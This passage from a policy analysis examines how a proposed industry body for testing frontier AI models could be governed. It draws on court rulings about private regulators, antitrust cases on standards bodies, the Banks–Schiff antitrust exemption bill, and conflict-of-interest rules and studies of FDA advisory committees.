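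They disagree about enforcement. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that the authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional because it could investigate, search, fine and sue people without the FTC's permission. The FTC can review a fine or suspension afterwards, but the penalty usually applies in the meantime. Duncan gives the example of a veterinarian who forgot two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The authority's investigators searched the trailer, and he received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

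The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC could restrain the authority through new rules and reconsider its penalties from scratch. The Fifth Circuit replied that the FTC cannot use a rule to take away powers that Congress gave the authority. FBT Gibbons reported that, as of July 2026, the Fifth Circuit had put its ruling on hold, the states that lost in the Sixth Circuit had asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, and the authority planned to seek review of the Fifth Circuit's decision.

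The authority had defended itself by pointing to FINRA. Duncan rejected the comparison because the SEC has far more control over enforcement than the FTC does:

| Power | SEC and FINRA | FTC and the horseracing authority |
|---|---|---|
| Change the private body's rules | SEC can | FTC can, since the amendment |
| Review penalties | SEC can | FTC can |
| Investigate and enforce the rules directly | SEC can | FTC cannot |
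| Sue violators in federal court | Only the SEC | Only the authority |
| Remove board members | SEC can, for cause | Only the authority's board |
| End the private body's regulatory role | SEC can | FTC cannot |

Duncan expressed no opinion on whether FINRA's own arrangement is constitutional.

The horse owners also argued, citing *Carter Coal*, that the authority let self-interested people regulate their competitors. They lost on this point because the law bars anyone with a financial interest in the horses it covers from the authority's board, and the owners had offered little evidence of conflicts beyond the members' biographies. A board that included employees of AI developers could not use the same defence. Like FINRA, which has industry governors, it would have to depend more on the agency overseeing it.

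### Compulsion and its price

A private body with binding power over competitors therefore needs a public agency that can change its rules and stop a drastic penalty before it takes effect. The Fifth Circuit would also require the agency to control the body's investigations and lawsuits. But legal authority alone is not enough. The SEC had most of the powers in the table while Nasdaq's dealers were keeping their spreads wide, and outsiders still had to expose the practice.

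A purely voluntary body can avoid the nondelegation problem because it exercises no government power, although competition law still applies to it. SAFA, as reported, would be such a body. But a developer could refuse to join a voluntary body, or leave when a test went badly, whereas a broker that leaves FINRA has to give up its business. Under Hassabis's plan, participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Once participation became compulsory, an agency would need real power over the body, and developers used to running their own tests would have reason to resist that oversight.

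## How can members use a standard against rivals, and how does competition law respond?

Members of a voluntary standards body must still obey competition law. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that loses business because of such an agreement can sue for three times its losses. In three cases that reached the Supreme Court, a manufacturer complained that competitors had used a technical body's safety rules against its product.

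### The burner without a seal

Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, whose members included pipeline companies, gas distributors and manufacturers of competing burners, tested burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. It refused to approve Radiant Burners' product. The company alleged that the tests were not objective because some of its competitors influenced them, and that two distributors refused to provide gas for use in its burners (*Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1961).

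The trial court dismissed the case for failing to describe a violation of the law. The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake and let the suit continue. It did not decide whether the tests were biased.

The refusal of gas probably did more damage than the missing seal, because householders could have ignored the seal but could not use a gas burner without gas. AI developers could be cut off in a similar way, because many rent computing power from a few large companies, including Google, a planned founder of SAFA. If these companies agreed not to run any model without a SAFA certificate, a small developer could be in much the same position as Radiant Burners. A cloud company that adopted this policy on its own would face less legal risk, since the ban on restraints of trade covers agreements, not decisions a firm makes alone.

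### An answer to his own question

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) relies on volunteers from industry and government to write and interpret its codes. The codes are advisory, but 46 states had adopted the boiler code. That code covers a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 it lost an important customer to Hydrolevel, whose version included a time delay.

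The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes what M&M did next. John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin then drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get the answer "no". Another M&M vice president signed it.

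ASME's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, as they did with any question for his subcommittee. The rules let a chairman reply without consulting the other members if he treated the reply as "unofficial", so Hardin alone answered a question he had helped to write. An ASME employee signed the answer without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery.

The reply warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. An appeals court later pointed out that the risk depends on where the installer puts the device. If the water can drop by one centimetre during the delay, for instance, a device mounted two centimetres above the danger level still acts in time. But the reply allowed M&M's salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

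Hydrolevel demanded a correction in March 1972. ASME conceded that the code did not forbid time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the original letter and added a warning suggested by James, who by then chaired the subcommittee. Customers remained wary. After a newspaper article in 1974, ASME investigated, concluded that all its officials had acted properly and commended James for being forthright. His part in drafting the question became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued a few months later. Before the trial, it sold all its assets for salvage value, keeping only the lawsuit.

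ASME argued that it should not be liable because it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court ruled against it, six to three. Five of the justices relied on "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders had good reason to take Hardin's answer as ASME's. They reasoned that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse, and that if it were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would be better off not knowing what its volunteers were doing.

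The dissenting justices objected that one fraudulent answer had exposed a non-profit society to crippling damages, although the society received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. That is a fair point about the size of the penalty, but a second reader with no stake in the market might have prevented the fraud at little expense, because they could have spotted the gap in the reasoning. Barring James from answering questions about competitors would not have helped, because he wrote the question and left the reply to the chairman.

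A body that tests AI models would receive similar questions, such as whether a new kind of safeguard satisfies a requirement. If an engineer at a competing developer informally answered no, the company that built the safeguard could lose customers before anyone reviewed the answer. The Court left open how it would treat an honest mistake, noting that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support in health or safety.

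### The packed meeting

The National Fire Protection Association draws its members from industry, labour, universities, insurers, medicine, fire services and government. Its electrical code allowed builders to run wiring through steel tubes called conduit. A maker of plastic conduit proposed allowing plastic conduit too, and one of the association's professional panels agreed. The proposal then needed only a simple majority of the members who attended the 1980 annual meeting.

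According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the country's largest producer of steel conduit agreed with other steel companies and sales agents to pack that meeting. They signed up new members whose only function was to vote against plastic conduit. The proposal failed, and the association's board rejected an appeal.

A jury found the steel producer liable, but the trial judge overturned the verdict because American companies have a broad right to petition their government. This right, called *Noerr* immunity after a 1961 case, protects competitors who lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt a rival. Many states and cities routinely adopted the electrical code, so the producer argued that influencing the code was a way of influencing legislation.

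The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. The association did not become a legislature just because legislatures copied its code, since it was a private body whose members included companies with a financial reason to restrict competition. The steel companies had complied with the letter of the association's rules, but this did not protect them. The Court held that a standard can be expected to help competition only if safeguards stop interested members from biasing it, and the association's rules had not stopped them.

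The professional panel had judged the proposal on its technical merits, but people who had joined just to vote overruled it. A balance rule for the committee that drafts an AI standard would offer little protection if an open meeting had the final say.

The ruling made the steel producer liable only for the code's direct effect on the market, for example when an insurer refused to accept plastic conduit. When a government validly imposes a restriction, the companies that asked for it are immune. If Congress wrote SAFA's tests into law, a developer that could not pass them would have trouble suing the companies that had lobbied for the law, even if it could have sued them while the tests were voluntary.

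### What competitors may do together

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", meaning that no justification can make them legal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Many standards pass easily. A shared AI test, for example, could help competition by letting a small developer convince customers that its model is as safe as a famous company's.

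Public safety is a weak defence for limits on competition, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was good for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. An agreement on how to measure danger is easier to defend than an agreement to limit competition for the sake of safety.

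Congress has since reduced the risk that ASME faced. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 lets a standards organisation limit its liability to actual damages, instead of triple damages, if it notifies the antitrust agencies of its work. It also requires courts to judge the organisation's standards work by the rule of reason. But the act doesn't protect the companies that take part, so the steel producers could not have used it. It also covers only organisations that are open to those affected, balance their interests and offer an appeal, so a body controlled by three developers might not qualify.

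The 2004 act amended an older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which gives joint research ventures similar help. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. Just Security adds that the law is suited to formal contracts, but an engineer who discovers a new attack may want to call a counterpart at another company the same day.

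The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies broader protection but requires much closer supervision. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors when national defence requires one. A federal official chairs the meetings at which the companies draw up the agreement, and the antitrust agencies receive a transcript. The Attorney General must find in writing that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. A company that acts within the agreement has a defence against antitrust suits, unless it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. The supervision resembles the conditions that the Justice Department had set for industry committees by the 1950s.

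### Do AI developers need a waiver?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged AI developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He asked the US government to mediate between the companies or grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about what Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes as a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

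Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He compared this to digging a moat. The combination is more worrying than either request alone because regulation can raise newcomers' costs, while an exemption allows established companies to stop competing with each other.

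Other current and former officials doubt that developers need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. The department also has a formal business review procedure, in which it tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a "ruse". They propose their own way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

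Companies have some reason to want more than an official's assurance. The plaintiffs in *Radiant Burners*, *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube* were all private companies, and an informal assurance from the Justice Department does not prevent a competitor from suing. Just Security likewise notes that such assurances do not rule out suits by private plaintiffs or under state law, and adds that business reviews often take months. In late 2024 the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

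But the threat of a private suit also protects a small developer from a biased test. Hydrolevel got no help from ASME's internal investigation. If an exemption covered the wrong conduct, a developer in Hydrolevel's position could complain only to the body that had harmed it.

It is hard to tell how much antitrust law is holding developers back. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more advanced one. American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale. If lawyers have stopped even this discussion, they are probably being too cautious, since resisting a common attacker does little to reduce competition.

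Other evidence suggests that fear of antitrust liability doesn't always keep the companies from talking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei published his essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies apart, and an antitrust waiver would not change either.

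### What the Banks and Schiff bill would allow

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. The bill would protect companies that share information or assistance in good faith about certain AI risks, including theft by hostile countries, help with weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control. It would also protect companies that agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce these risks.

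The part of the bill about delays would change the law far more than the part about information, which the sponsors emphasise. Their summary, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), opens with distillation and reports that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It lists Google among the bill's supporters.

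The bill contains safeguards against abuse. A company that relied on it would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct served any other purpose. It could use shared information only for security, and would need internal controls to limit other uses. Before starting a joint delay, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the planned restriction. A Just Security article, whose authors gave the sponsors' offices input on the bill, describes abuse as highly unlikely.

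The text gives less protection than that judgement implies:

- The department would receive notice of a delay but would not have to approve it. The bill sets no waiting period and no limit on how long a delay could last, and it keeps the notice secret from the public. A small developer might never learn why several cloud companies had all stopped hosting its model.
- The sponsors' summary promises that price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts would stay illegal. In the bill, that list applies only to the protection for sharing information. Companies that agreed on a delay would still have to prove that they had no other substantial purpose, but the bill does not rule out a boycott in so many words.
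- The bill protects agreements to limit the use or release of "artificial intelligence", without specifying that it must be the companies' own. Several large companies could try to use this wording to defend an agreement against a competitor's model.
- If the companies prove their safety purpose, the Attorney General can stop a delay only by showing that it would probably increase AI security risks overall. Harm to competition would not be enough.

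In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed an earlier draft that would have given officials more power, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Companies would have had to notify both the Federal Trade Commission and the Attorney General, and either could have removed the protection by determining that the companies were behaving in an unreasonably anticompetitive way. The July bill leaves out the commission, whose chairman has since become the best-known sceptic of an exemption.

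The Senate version went to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*, 2026), and the House version is at the same stage (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9914 (119th) Legislative Design*, 2026). Senators also sought a faster route by trying to attach the exemption to defence legislation, according to a September report by Gold (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

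### Sharing threats, agreeing on tests and agreeing to wait

People who argue over an exemption from competition law treat very different agreements alike. An agreement carries more legal risk the more it concerns what developers sell rather than what they know.

| Agreement | Example | Possible abuse | Legal risk now | Effect of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | Swapping details of accounts that copy models | Revealing customers, prices or launch plans | Low, if the data are technical | Protects it, if companies use the data only for security |
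| Agreeing on tests | A common test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks | A pass mark or format that suits the members' own models | Moderate, depending on procedure and on what happens to a model that fails | Protects the exchange of test methods, but is unclear on certificates that exclude rivals |
| Agreeing to delay | Holding back new models for three months | Protecting current products from better ones | High | Protects it after notice to the Justice Department |

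Cybersecurity offers a useful precedent for sharing threat data. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Companies were still uncertain, so Congress added a statutory protection in 2015. A similar statement on AI would take little time or money, and a narrow statute could then deal with private lawsuits. But statutory protection can be fragile. According to ArcaMax, political objections have helped delay a long-term renewal of the 2015 law.

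Developers probably do not need an exemption from competition law to agree on tests. They need procedures that would have stopped Hardin and the steel producers: independent review of every interpretation, voting rules that prevent newcomers from overwhelming the vote, and an appeal to people who do not work for a competitor. They should also publish the test's purpose and let each customer decide what a failure means. An agreement to test products already on sale is even less risky. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating one, under which each would test the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data.

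An agreement between rivals to delay releases is the hardest case for competition law. OpenAI needed no waiver to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, because it decided alone. If it had agreed with Google that both would hold back new models until the spring, customers would have lost several months of competition between the two companies. Holland & Knight warns that such a pact can look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and Just Security acknowledges that a court might condemn a coordinated limit on releases per se. As Mondaq notes, the 2014 statement does not settle this, because it dealt with technical information, not product timing. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether a joint slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

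The motives behind a delay are also the hardest to verify. A developer whose next model is three months late gains from a three-month pause, even if it believes the pause is necessary. Under the bill, a court would have to decide whether that gain was an insubstantial part of the developer's purpose, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's files.

Developers could avoid the problem if the government set the delay. Just Security gives the example of companies that would like to give officials more than the 30 days of voluntary access that an executive order requests, but fear falling behind competitors. A law that required 90 days would impose the same wait on all of them without an agreement between them, and *Noerr* immunity would let them ask for it together. If only a few companies had to pause, the government could instead sponsor an agreement under the Defense Production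 Act, with an official present.

Both routes require a government that wants a delay. President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September, according to Fladgate, so developers may not find a government sponsor even if the danger is real. This is the best argument for letting them coordinate a pause without one. The argument would be stronger if the bill also required an end date for each pause, required the notice to be published once secrecy was no longer necessary, and let the Justice Department stop a pause whose harm to competition outweighed its safety benefits.

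## What do conflict-of-interest rules require, and do they work?

While competition law governs agreements between companies, conflict-of-interest law governs people who work for or own part of a company and also help the government make decisions. US conflict-of-interest rules are strict about decisions on a single company but looser about industry-wide rules, which would take up much of an AI standards body's time.

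### The criminal bar and the ways around it

Section 208 of the federal criminal code, which dates from 1962, makes it a crime for officials to take part in a government matter when they know it affects their own finances. The current text is in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The ban also covers matters that affect the finances of an official's spouse, minor children, business partners or outside employer. Giving advice counts as taking part, so an adviser without a vote can break the law. Section 208 applies to any "particular matter", from one company's application to a regulation for its industry, whereas the Lever Act's 1917 clause covered only contracts and orders. Section 208 does not apply to broad policy that affects large and varied groups of people.

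The bar also applies to officials who are looking for a job. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) gives the example of a Food and Drug Administration employee who is writing research rules for prescription drugs. Once she starts discussing a job with a drug company, she must stop working on the rules. Even telling a recruiter that she would like to talk after her current project counts as seeking a job. AI developers want to hire people with the skills to test their models, and a CAISI tester who gave a developer's recruiter any answer except a refusal would have to stop testing that developer's model.

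The official who appointed someone can waive the bar, in writing and in advance, after finding that the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the person's work. For temporary advisers on federal advisory committees only, the official can instead find that the government's need for the adviser outweighs the potential conflict. An agency that believed only five companies understood frontier models could use this second test to admit employees of all five, however large their conflicts. The public can request a copy of either type of waiver, though the agency may withhold some details.

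The law calls these temporary advisers special government employees. They may work for up to 130 days in any 365, with or without pay, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. They are exempt from section 209, which stops outsiders from adding to an official's government salary, so a company can keep paying an executive who advises the government, as companies did with the dollar-a-year men. But section 208 still covers these advisers, so the executive needs an exemption or a waiver to advise on anything that affects the company.

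### Experts and representatives

A company's employee can avoid section 208 by serving as a representative, because representatives do not count as government employees. They speak for a group, such as manufacturers or farmers, and nobody expects them to be impartial.

Agencies have misused the "representative" label. In April 2004, GAO reported that at least three agencies had long appointed most or all of their committee members as representatives, even when they wanted advice on behalf of the government. This meant the agencies did not have to review those members for conflicts of interest. Unclear guidance from the Office of Government Ethics was part of the cause. GAO asked the office to explain that members generally cannot serve as representatives of people who share a field of expertise, and the office issued new guidance that July. Four years later, GAO told Congress that some agencies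 might still be misusing the label.

By this reasoning, a committee member could represent AI developers but not the field of machine learning. If an agency wants a developer's engineer to judge whether a test is sound, it should appoint her as a special government employee and check what shares she owns.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to both committees of experts and committees of representatives. It requires an agency to balance the points of view on a committee fairly and to hold most meetings in public. The act does not specify how many seats each interest may have, so an agency has wide freedom to decide what counts as balance. *Twisted Advice*, a report by the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, charged that people with industry ties dominated many committees of representatives. It also proposed that experts who needed a waiver should not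 be allowed to vote.

The act covers only groups that a federal agency sets up or uses for advice. SAFA, as reported, could meet in private and choose its members as it liked.

### Five developers and four public members

Recusal works poorly when most of a board's members share a conflict. Suppose a board has five members from AI developers and four members of the public. When it reviews one developer's model, that developer's member withdraws, leaving four members from each group. If the vote is tied, the model stays off the market if it needs the board's approval, but goes on sale if the board needs a majority to block it.

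Suppose a board of five developers and four public members is choosing a test that every developer must pass. If nobody withdraws, the developers can adopt a lax test even if every public member objects. If all five developers withdraw, the public members decide without a vote from anyone who builds the models.

Federal rules would often let all five vote if the board were an advisory committee. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) lets a special government employee on such a committee take part in a "matter of general applicability" despite a conflict from her job, as long as the matter affects her employer only as part of a class. For example, a chemist at a drug company developing an AIDS vaccine may help write standards for all AIDS vaccine trials.

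The exemption has limits that could remove some of the developers:

- It does not cover shares in the employer. An engineer who owns $20,000 of stock in a missile contractor cannot join a committee's work on new missiles that affects the contractor, unless he gets a waiver or a separate exemption for securities applies. Since AI developers often pay staff partly in shares, this limit could exclude many of their employees.
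- It does not cover independent contractors, which include some consultants, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Ethics Training for Special Government Employees*. A professor who earns a small fee from a developer might have to withdraw from a vote in which the developer's full-time engineer could take part, provided she owned no shares.
- It does not apply if the matter has a "special or distinct effect" on the employer. The regulations use the same phrase in an exemption for university staff. Their example is a grant programme that only two or three universities have the equipment to win, which would have a distinct effect on each. A test that applied to just three AI developers might fail for the same reason, while five is harder to call.

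The four-to-four example understates how strict the federal rules are when a board reviews a single company's product. A competitor may gain if the board rejects a model, so the competitor's employee can have a conflict too. The exemption for jobs does not apply, because reviewing one model is not a matter of general applicability, so all five developers might have to withdraw.

| Decision | Who withdraws | Developers voting | Public members voting |
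|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's model | Only that developer's member | 4 | 4 |
| One developer's model | Every member whose employer would gain or lose | 0 | 4 |
| A test for all developers | Nobody, because the exemption for jobs applies | 5 | 4 |
| A test for all developers | Three members who own shares and have no waiver | 2 | 4 |
| A test for all developers | All five developers | 0 | 4 |

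The developers thus have the most votes on the rules that would affect every model, which are also the rules they are most likely to agree on.

A board with binding votes would not be an advisory committee, so it could not use the exemption. If its members were federal officials, the developers among them would need waivers to vote on a test for the industry. If the board were private, section 208 would not apply, and the board's bylaws would determine who had to withdraw.

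Central banking provides a precedent for a broader exemption. Commercial bankers sit on the boards of the regional Federal Reserve Banks, and the 2014 regulations let them help set lending rates that apply to all banks. A director could also vote on a loan to another bank in hazardous condition, even a competitor, but not on a loan to his own bank if it was in that condition.

### Limiting an industry's share of the seats

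A balance rule addresses the shared conflict directly by limiting how many seats an industry can hold. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write standards in the United States. Its procedures sort committee members into interest categories, such as producers, users and people with a general interest. The usual criterion is that no category should make up more than a third of a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority of any other committee.

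The board of five developers and four public members would fail both tests. On a nine-member committee for a safety standard, developers could have at most three seats. The other six members could outvote them even if no developer withdrew. Even if adopting a standard took two-thirds of the votes, the developers would need one more vote to block it.

ANSI's criterion is clearer than the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement for balance, but its result depends on how the organisation sorts its members into categories. A cloud company that builds its own AI models and also rents computing power to other developers could present itself as a producer, a supplier or a user. Two companies with the same interest might then fall into different categories.

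### How drug advisers with industry ties voted

To test whether conflicts of interest affect votes, researchers have studied the committees that advise the FDA on drugs. Most members are outside scientists, some of whom own shares in drug companies or do paid work for them. The committees often vote on whether the FDA should approve a drug, but the FDA makes the final decision.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 FDA committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. Lurie and colleagues worked with Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. Committee members and voting consultants declared a conflict in 28% of their appearances, but only about 1% of members' appearances led to a recusal.

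The voting analysis used 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. It mainly compared people with and without ties at the same meeting, because comparing across meetings could confuse the effect of a tie with the quality of the drug. It left out unanimous votes, which cannot reveal a difference between the two groups.

Advisers voting on a drug were 20% more likely to support it if they had ties to a competitor of its maker than if they had no such ties (95% confidence interval 12% to 28%). For ties to any affected company, the difference was 10%. Advisers with ties to the maker itself appeared less likely to support its drug, but that estimate came from only 11 meetings and was too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

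The result for competitors is the opposite of what one would expect from rivals, who should be glad to see the drug fail. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may indicate a favourable attitude to the industry. If so, putting people from competing companies on a panel may not produce the opposition that Krishna and Morgan's model requires. But a scientist who consults for a competitor has less reason to want the drug to fail than the competitor's own employees do.

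The ties made little difference to the committees' decisions. Removing everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have changed the majority at any of them. A few votes did matter at a 2005 meeting outside the study, on painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers voted for the drugs 93% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. Without those advisers, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

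### One company or several

A larger study, *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), separated advisers with ties to one company from advisers with ties to several. It analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011, and estimated how members' financial ties changed their odds of voting for the sponsor, the company behind the drug. Odds are the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote. The last column below converts the results into percentages for a drug that a member without ties would be equally likely to support or oppose.

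| Member's ties | Odds compared with a member without ties | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times, not statistically significant | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times | 60% |
| Service on advisory boards for the sponsor only | 4.97 times | 83% |

Pham-Kanter concluded that members with ties to the sponsor alone were biased towards it, while members with ties to several companies were not. This is plausible, because someone who works for several competitors has less to lose by disappointing any one of them. But the evidence that the two groups differ is weaker than her conclusion suggests. A rough calculation from her published figures gives a 95% range of about 0.8 to 1.75 for members with ties to the sponsor and its competitors. That range includes 1.49, the estimate for members with ties to the sponsor alone, so the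 two groups may be equally biased. The estimate for advisory boards is clearly above 1 but very uncertain, with a range of roughly 1.6 to 15.

*Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a paper which argued that conflicts had little practical effect on the outcome of votes. A conflict can still influence one member without changing a committee's majority.

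Employees of AI developers on a joint board would each depend on one company for their income, so they most resemble the advisers in Pham-Kanter's study who had ties to the sponsor alone. A salary is probably a stronger tie than an occasional consulting fee. An independent auditor who tests models for several developers is more like the advisers with ties to several companies. The drug studies therefore give some reason to prefer such auditors to developers' employees when a board votes on one company's model. The studies are less informative about a vote on a common test, because an auditor paid by several developers may want to please all of them.

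### What votes cannot show

A vote for the sponsor may be correct, and advisers with ties could vote better than everyone else if they know more about the drug. Researchers would have to compare the votes with what later happened to patients to find out. It is also hard to tell whether a payment changed an adviser's opinion, since companies may prefer to hire scientists who already like their products.

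An adviser can also influence a decision before anyone votes, by persuading colleagues or raising doubts about a study. Lurie and colleagues looked for this by checking whether meetings with more conflicts produced more favourable votes, and found no relationship. The wording of the question may also affect the vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, covering 2010 to 2021, notes that committees received differently worded questions on the same regulatory issue. It also found that when the FDA and its advisers disagreed, the FDA was more likely to favour approval. Removing biased advisers may therefore do little to make an agency stricter.

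Researchers can study only the ties they know about. FDA officials told GAO that they relied on members to disclose their own interests and did not check other sources, which they considered unreliable or not directly relevant.

Companies can also influence the people who speak for the public. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a drug's sponsor had flown a public speaker to a meeting. In at least 32 cases, groups that appeared to represent patients had taken money from a company that the meeting could affect. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) observes that the FDA has paid less attention to such ties than to its scientists' ties. A board for AI could have the same problem if its public members came from universities or think tanks that developers fund. The board with four public members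 might then have fewer than four independent votes.

### Fewer waivers, at a price

Conflict-of-interest rules can change who takes part, even if their effect on the quality of decisions is unclear. In 2007 Congress capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant to its advisers. GAO cites two studies that found a fall in waivers between 1997 and the early 2010s and linked the decrease after late 2008 to that law. Congress lifted the cap in 2012, but the FDA still granted waivers to few meeting participants, between zero and almost 4% a year from fiscal year 2015 to 2024.

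GAO examined the two committees that review opioid painkillers. For 17 meetings between June 2018 and May 2025, the FDA issued 496 invitations, which led to 15 recusals and one waiver. The waiver went to a member with $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing companies, which was less than 5% of the member's investments outside property. The committee on cancer drugs had more conflicts, with 57 recusals and 24 waivers from 673 invitations over a similar period.

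The low numbers suggest that the FDA can usually find advisers without a disqualifying conflict. But strict rules can exclude people a committee needs. A 2005 meeting on a diabetes drug's heart risks had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. Medicine has many academic specialists who can replace an excluded member, whereas much of the knowledge about frontier AI models is inside the companies that build them. An AI board would probably lose more expertise under the same rules.

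Outsiders also have trouble judging whether the FDA applies its rules consistently. In 2019, the FDA withdrew its guidance on how it identifies financial conflicts. By March 2026 it had not published a replacement, although a 2012 law required guidance on how it reviews members' financial interests. The FDA publishes its waivers and the reasons for them, but these do not show how it treated members who did not get one.

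### A seat without a vote

The FDA can also hear from companies without giving them a vote. Its two opioid committees each have 11 core voting seats and may add one non-voting member who represents industry. The voting members can ask this person how companies make or test a product, knowing that the answers may reflect industry's interests.

The conflict-of-interest rules give the industry member more freedom than other members. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a panel is reviewing an artificial lens for the eye. The industry member may join the discussion even though she works for a competitor and owns its stock. A consumer representative who owns $30,000 of stock in the lens maker needs a waiver to take part. The difference makes sense because the panel expects the industry member to favour companies, but a consumer representative with a hidden reason to support the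 product would mislead it.

Federal law requires some drug committees to include an industry representative who is not directly affected by the matters under review. Such a person would be hard to find for frontier AI, where a decision about one model could affect every major competitor. A developer's employee who attended the review without a vote could still study a competitor's unreleased model, so non-voting seats are better suited to discussions of general test methods.

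Even a non-voting seat can damage public trust. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed, citing low public trust and the need to avoid potential conflicts. Vannevar Bush had the same worry about the NACA's industry members, though they could vote.

### Investors and executives who advise the president

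David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 as a special government employee. The exemption for industry-wide matters and the easier waiver test apply only to members of advisory committees, so neither covered his White House post. The White House instead gave him written waivers under the stricter test, which requires a finding that his financial interests are too small to be likely to affect his work.

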